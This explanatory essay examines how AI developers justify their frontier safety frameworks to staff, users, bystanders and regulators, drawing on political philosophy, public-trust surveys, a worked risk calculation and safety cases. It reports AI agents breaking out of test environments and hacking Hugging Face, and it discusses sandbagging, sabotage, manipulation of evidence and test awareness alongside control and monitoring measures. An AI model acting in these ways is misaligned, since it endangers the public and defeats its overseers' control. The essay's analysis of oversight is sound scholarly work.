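# How AI developers disclose and justify their safety frameworks to staff, users and regulators

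## What safety frameworks are and who has to judge them

A safety framework is a public policy that sets out how an AI developer assesses and limits severe risks from its most capable models. These risks include a model helping someone build a biological weapon, breaking into computer networks or escaping its developer's control. Anthropic (2023), which makes the chatbot Claude, aimed its first framework at events that kill thousands of people or do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's framework is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's is the Frontier Safety Framework.

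A safety framework should describe a company's practices and justify the claim that they keep risk at an acceptable level, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. Frameworks began as voluntary promises, but California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act have since attached legal duties to them. OpenAI (2026) now publishes a separate compliance framework that explains how its practices align with those laws.

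### The if-then rule

Most frameworks rest on the rule that if a model can do a certain dangerous thing, the company must have certain protections in place before going further.

The company starts with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI model to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which that route becomes possible. Next, it tests the model and tries to draw out everything the model can do, since a weak test would make a dangerous model look harmless. If the model falls short of the threshold, the company continues work under ordinary precautions. If the model reaches the threshold, the company has to apply safeguards. Some limit what people can do with the model, by training it to refuse certain requests, watching for misuse or restricting who gets access. Others protect the model's weights, the numerical values that make up a trained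 model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's restrictions. The company then judges the residual risk, the danger that remains with the safeguards in place. If that risk is still too high, the company delays release or stops further development.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains one such rule. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry when it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to deploy models at that level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". The higher "Critical" threshold is for a model that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or could make a dangerous agent from start to finish without human intervention. At that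 level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. Under this rule, OpenAI decides what counts as meaningful help and how much risk reduction is sufficient.

The framework has similar risk levels for cyberattacks, and in August 2026 a model came close to the highest one. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI had reached that conclusion the night before, based on internal evaluations and expert assessments. It did not claim to have shown that Astra had reached the critical level. Because tests of AI models are imprecise, a developer that waits for proof may get it too late.

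### From a proposal to the Seoul commitments

The idea came from METR, a research nonprofit, then called ARC Evals, that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) describes such a policy as specifying what level of AI capability a developer can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue until the protections improve. In METR's bioweapons example, if a model could walk a would-be terrorist through the laboratory work, its developer would need to be sure that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and that nobody could steal the model's weights. If the developer couldn't rule out misuse by users, it should not deploy the model even internally, and if it couldn't rule out theft, it should avoid developing further models with the same ability.

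METR wanted a good policy to cover limits, protections, evaluation, response and accountability. Accountability included ways for key stakeholders to verify that the company was keeping its commitments, opportunities for third-party criticism, and a safeguard against rushed or opaque changes to the policy. METR expected the approach to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought the worry was premature, because the decision to stop would depend on test results. It acknowledged that this argument holds only if the tests are accurate. It also expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient, and in October 2023 it edited its post after readers worried that it was offering these policies as a substitute for regulation.

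Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR's post, and Anthropic credits ARC Evals with substantial advice on it. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that American laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. A chess program is at level 1. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at level 2, for models with early signs of dangerous ability. It described level 3 as covering models that substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or show the first signs of being able to replicate themselves. Anthropic committed to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever it could build stronger models but could not yet meet the safety requirements for them. It left the higher levels undefined but promised to define level 4 before training any level 3 model.

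Governments took up the idea quickly. The British government asked leading developers for their safety policies ahead of the summit it hosted in November 2023, and its *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* names six that complied: Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta. On 21 May 2024, at the next summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories listed in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) include Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. Four more companies joined later.

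Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the following summit, in France in early 2025. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as copied in AGORA, requires the framework to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless reduced, and to explain how the company chose those thresholds. The company goes ahead only if it judges that the residual risk stays below the thresholds. In the extreme, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

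The Seoul text also requires signatories to tell the public how they carry out their commitments, with exceptions for details that would increase risk or expose business secrets out of proportion to the good that publishing them would do society. Signatories should give a fuller account to trusted actors, such as their home governments, "as appropriate". They must explain how, "if at all", governments, academics, civil society and the public take part in assessing the risks, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. If a company changes its approach, it must publish its reasons. However, each company decides for itself when the exceptions apply, and the text provides no penalty for breaking the commitments. In July 2025, a member of the British parliament asked how the government would make signatories honour their promises. The minister replied that the government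 expected them to do so and that its AI Security Institute was in discussions with the major developers (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

By December 2025, twelve companies had published frameworks, including ten of the original sixteen signatories. The table draws on METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares all twelve frameworks as they stood that month.

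| Company | Framework | Main dangers it covers | Capability thresholds | Conditions for halting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; automated AI research; cyber operations | Yes | Deployment and development |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | Biological and chemical threats; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Yes | Deployment and development |
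| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Yes | Deployment and development |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | Cyberattacks; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological weapons | Yes | Development |
| Naver | AI Safety Framework | Loss of control; misuse | No | Deployment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological threats | Yes | Deployment and development |
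| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | Biological threats; cyberattacks | Yes | Deployment and development |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | Malicious use such as malware; harmful outputs such as illegal discrimination | No | Neither |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | CBRN; cyberattacks; advanced autonomy | Yes | Deployment and development |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | CBRN; cyberattacks; automated AI research | Yes | Deployment |
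| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Malicious use; loss of control | Yes | Deployment |
| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | Cyberattacks; CBRN; persuasion; unlawful discrimination | No | Development |

So three of the twelve had no capability thresholds in METR's sense, although thresholds are the core of the if-then rule. Ten months after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed six other signatories that had published no such framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

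### The readers

A company's staff are the readers closest to the decisions. They build the models, run the tests and may have to carry out a release they have doubts about. METR's 2023 proposal allowed for a company that keeps scaling despite unsafe conditions because its rivals will not stop, but such a company was to tell its employees, its board and state authorities explicitly that its scaling was no longer safe.

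Users include individuals with a chatbot subscription and businesses that build a model into their own products. Stelling and colleagues point out that these businesses may inherit operational or legal risks from the developer. Both kinds of user can at least switch to another developer.

People who never use the product do not have that choice, but a pandemic started with a chatbot's help would harm them too. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) says that risk thresholds often concern externalities, the costs and benefits of a company's decisions for the rest of society. It therefore suggests that companies might publish their thresholds and consult those affected. Harm can also occur before a product is released. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face,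 another AI company.

Regulators read frameworks to see whether a developer meets its legal duties and whether the law needs to require more. Unlike ordinary readers, they may have the power to demand documents.

Few customers or legislators will compare twelve technical policies line by line, so most depend on outside experts such as METR and SaferAI to do it. Assessments so far have been unfavorable. Stelling and colleagues gave no company more than 34% on their criteria, and Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) concluded that the frameworks "have weak teeth".

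### Three questions about any framework

All these readers need to know whether the framework is good enough, whether the company is following it, and whether it will last. The answers can differ, since a company may strictly follow a weak framework or write an excellent one and ignore it.

Whether a framework is good enough depends on whether its thresholds and safeguards would keep risk at an acceptable level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) states in a footnote that there is no consensus on what level is acceptable, nor any clear way of deciding. Stelling and colleagues found that companies often define their thresholds with words like "severe" and attach no measurable condition to them. Two readers can therefore agree on the facts about a model and still disagree about whether it is safe enough to release.

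How well anyone can judge whether a company is following its framework depends on how its commitments are worded. In its 2023 guidance, the British government recommended thresholds so specific that several observers with the same information would agree on whether a model had met them. It acknowledged that the science of testing was too young for a fixed set of tests to catch every risk. Many companies' commitments are much less specific than the guidance recommended. Stelling and colleagues report that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. An outsider would find it hard to show that a company had failed to consider something. The same researchers warn that their scores measure written commitments, which may differ from what a company does in practice.

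It matters whether a framework will last, because its most important promises concern models that do not exist yet. A commitment to pause is worth little if the company can delete it the month before it would apply. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023. Five of them date from 2026, starting with a rewrite in February. Revising a policy is not wrong in itself, and Anthropic wrote in the first version that the policy would change as it learned more. But Stelling and colleagues argue that outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening when a company provides neither a record of its changes nor reasons for them.

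### Why the company knows more than its readers

The developer has most of the evidence on each of these questions. It builds the model, chooses the tests, runs them and decides which results to publish. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model unless the developer gives them access. Observers "with access to the same information", in the British government's phrase, might well agree on whether a model had crossed a threshold, but outsiders seldom have that access.

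The developer also has an interest in the result. When Anthropic launched its policy, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged in VentureBeat's *Anthropic's new policy takes aim at catastrophic AI risks* that a company faces a temptation to make the tests too easy when it both releases models and checks their safety. To counter this, Anthropic required board approval for any change to the policy. That puts a check on the people who run the tests, although the board is still part of the company.

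Some of the secrecy is justified, because an attacker could learn from a full account of how a model failed a bioweapons test. The Seoul text allows developers to withhold such details, but outside readers can't tell whether an omission is justified or merely convenient for the developer.

In 2026, OpenAI and other companies disclosed that AI agents had broken out of their test environments, often weeks or months after it happened. In some cases, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*, they disclosed this only after independent researchers had found the breakouts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that it had misled the public about the safety of its testing and that its lack of transparency left the true extent of the risk unknown. In Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes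 After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major laboratory has identified, and that OpenAI had since published detailed technical and independent reports. No court has ruled on the claims. The complaint alleges that OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, which is OpenAI's own count, given to the attorney general's office, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

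## Who is owed reasons, and what makes them acceptable

AI developers make decisions that put other people at risk, such as how large a chance of an engineered pandemic to accept. Staff, users, bystanders and regulators therefore all have grounds for asking how a developer reached that decision, though their grounds differ in kind and strength. A company doesn't owe its customers an explanation merely because it knows more than they do; a brewery, for example, can keep its recipe secret without wronging anyone.

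### Why each group has a claim

Staff are owed reasons because they do the work. An engineer who helps release a dangerous model bears some responsibility for what follows, and she can't decide whether to take part if her employer gives her its conclusion without the reasons. The company also needs people who can tell it when it is wrong. In *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing on trust in business, the philosopher Onora O'Neill distinguishes cultures of "mere compliance" from good ones, in which people check whether the company meets its standards and challenge breaches. Staff can't do this if the company hasn't explained its standards. Her co-author James Bardrick, then head of Citi in Britain, admitted that some of his employees still felt considerable pressure to perform in the short term, and he asked whether they really believed that the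 firm cared about more than results. Staff at an AI company may well ask the same about its safety framework when a release date is close.

Many users rely on AI chatbots. About half of American adults now use them, and one in five use them for medical advice, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026). Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that consent counts only if a person has a reasonable alternative, and that opting out of digital life altogether is too great a sacrifice to be one. On this view, a company can't justify itself just by saying that users agreed to its terms and conditions. The argument is weaker for chatbots, since an unhappy user can switch to a competitor. But she can't tell which company is safer unless both explain what they do about risk.

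The other half of American adults haven't agreed to anything. Lazar, a philosopher at the Australian National University, points out that users have no authority to impose the consequences of their own consent on other people. His example is personal data, which lets a company draw inferences about people who never shared theirs. A pandemic would do far more harm. Bystanders therefore have a stronger claim to an explanation than users do.

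Regulators ask for reasons on behalf of everyone else, and a company can tell them things it could not safely publish. Lazar gives the example of the armed forces, which are not expected to explain their use of AI to the enemy but should explain it, in a secure setting, to the elected representatives of the people they protect. By the same reasoning, a developer could keep the details of how it tested a model for bioweapons risks off its website and still give them to a regulator.

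### Lazar's argument about AI companies

Lazar writes about AI directly, while most of the philosophers and scientists who proposed tests for a good public justification had other institutions in mind. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. Power counts as governing when it is used to settle, implement and enforce the norms by which an institution works. In his view, social media companies govern when they police speech, and OpenAI governs when GPT-4 refuses a request on grounds only obscurely related to the company's terms of service. He argues that anyone who governs where the stakes are high needs a justified aim, proper procedures and the right to hold that power.

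He derives a publicity requirement from this, under which any reasonably competent member of the community must be able to work out whether the powerful are acting legitimately and with proper authority. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables at random, notifies each one directly and keeps no record. The next day one of them orders you to pick up some litter. She can't show that anyone appointed her, so it is hard to see why you should obey. The town failed to give her authority because it appointed her in secret.

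Lazar wants an explanation that is mostly about procedure. The company should be able to show which rules it applied, what evidence it used, who made the decision and who authorised them to make it. It doesn't have to explain the inner workings of a neural network, or every decision separately, as long as it can explain the system that produces its decisions. He thinks the company owes this explanation primarily to the political community as a whole, and only then to the people a decision affects.

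This argument fits some parts of safety frameworks better than others. A developer sets rules for its users when it restricts what they may do with its model, but it is less clear that it governs bystanders when it decides how much pandemic risk to tolerate, because it gives them no orders. It does have power over them in Lazar's sense, because it changes their prospects and they can't change the developer's. For bystanders, the argument about risks they never agreed to bear is still the better one.

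### Tests from politics, medicine and science

The philosopher John Rawls set the most demanding test, which he meant for the state. He writes in *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* that public reason "belongs to a conception of a well ordered constitutional democratic society". In such a society, citizens know which principles their institutions follow and know that other citizens accept them too. Lazar roughly summarizes Rawls as holding that a reason is public if members of the community could not reasonably reject it as a basis for acting on their behalf. Lazar would accept a weaker test, and thinks it probably matters more that the reasons are on the public record, where people can object to them.

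Norman Daniels and James Sabin wanted a test that a working institution could apply. Their problem was how to decide which treatments to provide when there isn't enough money for all of them, and they called their answer accountability for reasonableness. *Who decides who goes first?*, an article on healthcare rationing, quotes their own definition. The reasons for important limits "should be publicly available", and they must be reasons that "fair-minded" people can agree are relevant to caring for patients with limited resources. *Adoption of an innovation to repair aortic aneurysms at a Canadian hospital*, which uses the test to evaluate one hospital's decision, sets out four conditions:

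- **Publicity:** people can find out both the decision and the reasons for it.
- **Relevance:** the reasons are ones that fair-minded people can agree bear on the matter.
- **Revision and appeal:** people can challenge a decision, and new information can change it.
- **Enforcement:** someone makes sure that the process really works this way.

*Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* describes fair-minded people as those who want to cooperate on terms they can justify to each other. It allows enforcement to be either voluntary or public, so an AI company could claim to meet the enforcement condition by policing itself, an arrangement its critics object to.

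A decision can pass this test and still be wrong. *From General Principles to Procedural Values*, which applies the test to digital health, draws an analogy with a fair trial, where one can accept a "not guilty" verdict as legitimate while disagreeing with it. Badano (2017) argues in *If You’re a Rawlsian, How Come You’re So Close to Utilitarianism* that Daniels's version leaves too much room for bad decisions. It gives cost-effectiveness calculations a large role, which allows an institution to sacrifice some individuals for the sake of a group. The same worry applies to AI, because a developer could follow a fair procedure and still conclude that the benefits to millions of users outweigh a small chance of killing people who never used its product.

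O'Neill argues that transparency only puts content in the public domain, and that people with little time or knowledge often can't find, understand or assess it (O'Neill and Bardrick). She belonged to the working group behind the Royal Society's *Science as an open enterprise* (2012), which says scientists must do more than release their data. The data must be accessible, so that people can readily find them, and intelligible to those who want to scrutinise them. They must be assessable, so that readers can judge the claims and the people making them, including whether a claim is speculation, who paid for the work and what conflicts of interest its authors have. They must also be usable by others for their own purposes.

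The Royal Society adds that different audiences need different versions. A drug regulator has well-defined rules about what data must come with a clinical trial application. A patient support group might want the same data, but it is much harder to work out what to give them. A single document on an AI company's website is unlikely to suit its engineers, a hospital that buys its software and a worried member of the public.

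### One sentence, four readers

OpenAI promises to hold back models that reach its High threshold for biology and chemistry until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". The promise is public and easy to read, but the word "sufficiently" leaves unclear how far the risks must be reduced.

A safety researcher at OpenAI has the best chance of understanding the sentence, because she may have seen the test results. Suppose she thinks the safeguards are too weak. To win the argument, she would have to show that the remaining risk is above some level, but the sentence doesn't specify one. Her manager can look at the same results and call the safeguards sufficient. How far she can take her objection then depends on the company's internal channels.

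A hospital choosing between two chatbots wants to know which developer runs the smaller risk. It can understand OpenAI's promise but cannot use it to compare the developers, because a rival could copy the promise word for word and mean something laxer by it.

A bystander would want to know what OpenAI weighed against her safety. "Sufficiently minimized" could mean that the risk is below a fixed ceiling, or that OpenAI has reduced it as far as it can without annoying too many legitimate users. Many fair-minded people would accept a ceiling but reject a trade-off that puts them in danger for the users' benefit. Because the phrase fits both readings, she can't tell which reason she is supposed to accept, so the promise fails both Daniels and Sabin's relevance condition and Rawls's test. It also gives her no way to appeal.

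A regulator may have the power to demand the evidence she lacks. But to show that OpenAI had broken this promise, the regulator would have to prove that the company's own judgement was unreasonable or insincere, which would be much harder than proving that a risk had passed a stated limit.

Other passages in a framework can supply some of what one sentence lacks, such as who decides. OpenAI could still write a better sentence, promising to release the model only if novices who used it for a month got no further towards making a dangerous pathogen than novices who had only a search engine. It could also say who would judge the result and how outsiders could contest it. Some readers would think that bar too low, but they would at least know what they were disagreeing about.

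Developers do have a reason for loose wording. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) proposes a law requiring developers to explain how they assess and mitigate "unreasonable risk", but does not specify how much risk is unreasonable. Anthropic argues that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. That is a good reason to keep the tests flexible, but a weaker one for leaving the acceptable amount of risk unstated, because a limit on the chance of a mass-casualty attack doesn't go out of date when tests improve.

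Vague terms cause more trouble once they enter the law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint for regulating advanced AI across the United States. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the blueprint's provisions on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on the term "severe risk", which the blueprint does not define. The institute argues that whether anything is enforceable depends on defining such terms.

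### What surveys show about public trust

Surveys show that most Americans are not content to let AI companies judge their own safety, though surveys can't settle what companies owe the public. The polling firm Verasight asked about this most directly in *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). Anthropic has also surveyed the American public, and TokenFeed's *Americans trust AI companies less than almost anything else* reports the sample size and dates of Anthropic's survey. The table shows the Verasight and Anthropic results alongside Pew's.

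| Survey | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, 17–23 February 2026 | Confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% have not too much or none |
| Pew Research Center | Same | Confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 67% have not too much or none |
| Anthropic | 51,993 Americans, November–December 2025 | Trust in AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% trust them |
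| Verasight | 1,690 US adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Whom the AI industry's proposed regulations are "primarily designed" to serve | Companies 43%; the public 9%; both equally 15%; not sure 33% |
| Verasight | Same | Who should generally have the final say when government and AI companies disagree over safety | Government 49%; companies 16%; not sure 35% |
| Verasight | Same | Requiring companies to publicly disclose safety-test results for their most powerful systems | 89% support; 11% oppose |

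People who distrust AI companies don't necessarily trust regulators. Pew Research Center reports that the share of Americans who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI rose from 62% in 2024, while the share who doubt the companies stayed at 59%. People may prefer the government to have the final say even if they expect it to do the job badly.

The 89% in favour of disclosure probably overstates how settled people's views are. The question mentions no drawbacks, and Verasight's published results for it include no "not sure" answer. About a third of people chose "not sure" on the two questions in the table that offered it. When Verasight asked whether people trusted the US government or Anthropic more to determine whether a model was safe, 56% said they didn't know enough about the situation to have an opinion, 30% chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic.

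In a 2025 poll by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result, according to Public Citizen, an advocacy group that favours regulation. In the same poll, 72% wanted independent experts to test AI products. Gallup (2026), in a survey with Bentley University, found that Americans' views of AI had become less favourable after improving for two years. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* reports that 31% of respondents said they did not trust businesses at all to use AI responsibly.

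These figures measure trust in the companies, since none of the questions in the table mentions safety frameworks. They are weak evidence of what people would think of a particular document, but they suggest that a company can't expect readers to take its word for what is "sufficient".

### Whether only experts can judge

Giving the public reasons may seem pointless if more than half of them don't feel able to say whom they trust on a model's safety. Most people could not judge a bioweapons evaluation even if the developer published it in full. Scientists are also laypeople outside their own fields. The Royal Society remarks that an immunologist is likely to have a poor understanding of cosmology. Medicine seems to support leaving such judgments to experts, since most patients would choose a treatment that works better for reasons nobody understands over a less effective one that doctors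 can explain.

Lazar answers that medicine has advantages that most uses of AI lack. Trials can show whether a treatment works, patients have good reasons to trust their doctors, and both want the patient to recover. Safety frameworks largely lack these advantages. Developers cannot run a trial to measure how often a chatbot causes a pandemic, and they earn money by releasing the models they assess.

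People can also judge experts without sharing their expertise. The Royal Society acknowledges that most citizens have little choice but to rely on what they can tell about scientific practice and standards. They can ask whether independent specialists have checked the work and whether its authors stood to gain from the result. In O'Neill and Bardrick, O'Neill says that judging whether to trust an institution means judging its honesty, competence and reliability. She uses Bernie Madoff, who conned hundreds of investors out of billions of dollars over almost two decades, as a warning. His victims already trusted him and needed better grounds for deciding whether he deserved it.

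Philosophers disagree about how much knowledge a justification may assume. Some theories imagine citizens as better informed and better at reasoning than they really are, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Justification* explains. Lazar's reasonably competent citizen is closer to an ordinary person who makes an effort. She needs to follow only enough of the technical detail to tell whether the company is using its power properly.

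The objection is right about technical questions, such as whether a test drew out everything a model can do. The public needs experts who don't work for the company to judge those questions on its behalf. But how much risk of catastrophe to accept for a better chatbot is a question about values. A virologist can tell us how likely an outbreak is, but her opinion on whether the risk is worth taking should count for no more than anyone else's.

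### Whether a private company owes more than compliance

A company might reply that it owes the public only obedience to the law. Rawls gives this reply some support because his subject was the basic structure of society, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* notes. Later theories differ on whether anything besides coercion needs a public justification, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. OpenAI can't tax or imprison anyone, and legislators can pass a law if they want more from it.

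Daniels and Sabin, however, developed their test for managed care in the United States, where many of the health plans that decide which treatments to pay for are private businesses. A patient whose insurer refuses to pay for an operation has good reason to want an explanation, even if the refusal is legal. A bystander to an AI release is in a worse position than the patient, because she never chose to do business with the developer.

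Compliance can also mean very little when a company writes its own rules. Under Anthropic's 2025 proposal, a developer would publish its own framework and certify that it was following it, and lying about its compliance would be illegal. A company that made weak promises and kept them would satisfy such a law, so it would still have to defend the content of its framework on other grounds. In some areas there is no law to comply with. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar describes private companies governing parts of life that states have left "functionally ungoverned".

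Still, the objection identifies a real limit on what explanation can do. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that a company may improve how it sets rules and still have no credible link to a political community that could authorise it to set them. It calls for binding public-law constraints on companies' rulebooks and ways for affected people to contest and shape them. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) similarly describes Anthropic's efforts as a promising start but not enough to secure robust legitimacy, and calls for public oversight of private AI systems. On this view, a developer could explain its limit on pandemic risk perfectly and still have no right to choose that limit for everyone else.

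## The reasoning a framework has to set out

A developer that calls its risks acceptable has to connect how much risk it will tolerate to the tests it runs and the safeguards it builds. The full argument has five links: a risk tolerance, a model of how harm would happen, a capability threshold, a required safeguard strength, and the claim that the residual risk stays within the tolerance. Stelling and colleagues judge frameworks against a chain of this kind, which they borrow from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

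### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants to release a chatbot that is good at biology. All the numbers in this example are invented.

The developer begins with its risk tolerance, which is at most 20 expected deaths a year from pathogens that people make with the chatbot's help. "Expected" means averaged over all possible outcomes, so a 1 in 500 chance each year of an attack that kills 10,000 people counts as 20 deaths. Stelling and colleagues want a tolerance to specify both the probability and the severity of the harm, which would let a developer be stricter about a rare disaster than about frequent smaller harms with the same average.

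Next, the developer models how the harm would happen. It estimates that 50 people a year will make a serious attempt and that a successful attack would kill 10,000 people. It should base those estimates on an account of what an attacker has to do and which steps the chatbot makes easier. The developer also needs this account to know what to test.

The capability threshold follows from these figures. If the chatbot, without safeguards, gives each attacker a 1 in 25,000 chance of success, the expected deaths come to exactly 20 a year. The developer should set its threshold somewhat below that chance, because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. Its tests suggest the chance is 1 in 1,000, far above the threshold, so releasing the chatbot without safeguards would mean 500 expected deaths a year.

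To get from 500 to 20, the safeguards must stop at least 96% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The developer tests them and finds that they stop 98%, which cuts each attacker's chance to 1 in 50,000. It can then calculate the residual risk:

50 attempts a year × 1/50,000 chance of success × 10,000 deaths = 10 expected deaths a year

That is within the tolerance of 20, so under its own rule the developer may release the chatbot. If the safeguards stopped only 90% of those attempts, the expected number of deaths would be 50, and the developer would have to improve the safeguards or not release the chatbot.

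Readers can now argue with the developer about specifics. A biologist might think 10,000 deaths is too low, and a bystander might refuse to accept 20 expected deaths for a better chatbot. If the developer leaves out a step in its reasoning, readers are less able to do this.

| Missing link | What a reader can no longer check |
|---|---|
| Risk tolerance | Whether 10 expected deaths a year is within the developer's own limit, and whether the developer later relaxes that limit |
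| Model of harm | Why the threshold is near 1 in 25,000 and not 1 in 100, and whether the tests cover the steps that matter |
| Capability threshold | Whether the developer should have applied its safeguards earlier |
| Required safeguard strength | Whether stopping 98% of attempts is enough, or whether the developer would have settled for 90% |
| Residual-risk claim | Whether the other links add up, including for a thief who steals the model's weights and so avoids the chatbot's safeguards |

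### Safety cases

A developer can set out its reasoning in a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a chatbot that is safe enough for a few vetted biologists may be too dangerous for the general public. Safety-critical industries used safety cases long before AI developers took an interest in them.

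*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk. When Anthropic sketched some safety cases in 2024, it adopted a definition from the UK AI Safety Institute that requires the argument to be comprehensible as well as valid. Anthropic thought it probably infeasible to guarantee an AI system's safety mathematically, but it still wanted an argument that others could check, ideally one that put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It warned that a full case could easily be hundreds of pages long.

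Stelling and colleagues list three main types of argument. An inability argument is that the model can't do the dangerous thing. In the worked example, the developer could have used one if it had estimated from its tests that an attacker's chance of success was well below 1 in 25,000. The argument would fail if the tests missed an ability or the model hid one (sandbagging). A control argument is that the safeguards would prevent harm even if the model were capable of it, so it fails if an attacker or the model can get around them. An alignment argument is that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful. It is of little use against a human attacker who can trick the model into helping, and matters most when the danger comes from the model's own actions.

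Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows how the mix of arguments might change as models improve. One of its thresholds concerns AI systems that could sabotage the company that uses them, for instance by tampering with the training of their successors. Anthropic expects the safety argument to be fairly simple at first and to rely heavily on what the models can't do. As that argument becomes harder to maintain, a developer would add restrictions on the models' access, monitoring of their behaviour, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people. Once AI systems do much of the research behind risk assessments, Anthropic wants developers to consider that the systems may have manipulated the evidence.

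For each threshold in that policy, Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety. For known chemical and biological weapons, the argument must show that individuals and small teams won't become "significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe, but the recommendation doesn't specify how large an increase is significant. Anthropic admits that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment, and would prefer that third parties decide which arguments are adequate. It also says that it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

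### OpenAI's move towards safety cases

After its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it when it does a task well.) Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI called that "an aspirational north star" and was still working on a framework to codify its practices. It acknowledged that AI safety cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

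OpenAI's initial guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover deployment inside or outside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI recommends that developers stop rewarding models for cheating at their tasks, attack their own sandboxes to find gaps, and keep records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. A monitoring system should alert a member of staff and automatically pause a training run before it leads to harm. Developers should also track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set a level at which this recognition blocks further progress. These measures could provide good evidence for a control or alignment argument, but a developer could adopt all of them and still not know how much risk remained, or whether it was too much.

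In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi thought the plan would be "miles ahead of where we are today" if OpenAI fully implemented it, but did not know whether it would be enough.

By November OpenAI was saying that it had already introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. During training, OpenAI depends mostly on control, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models try to break out. It also monitors the models, because it concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it shouldn't rely on sandboxes alone.

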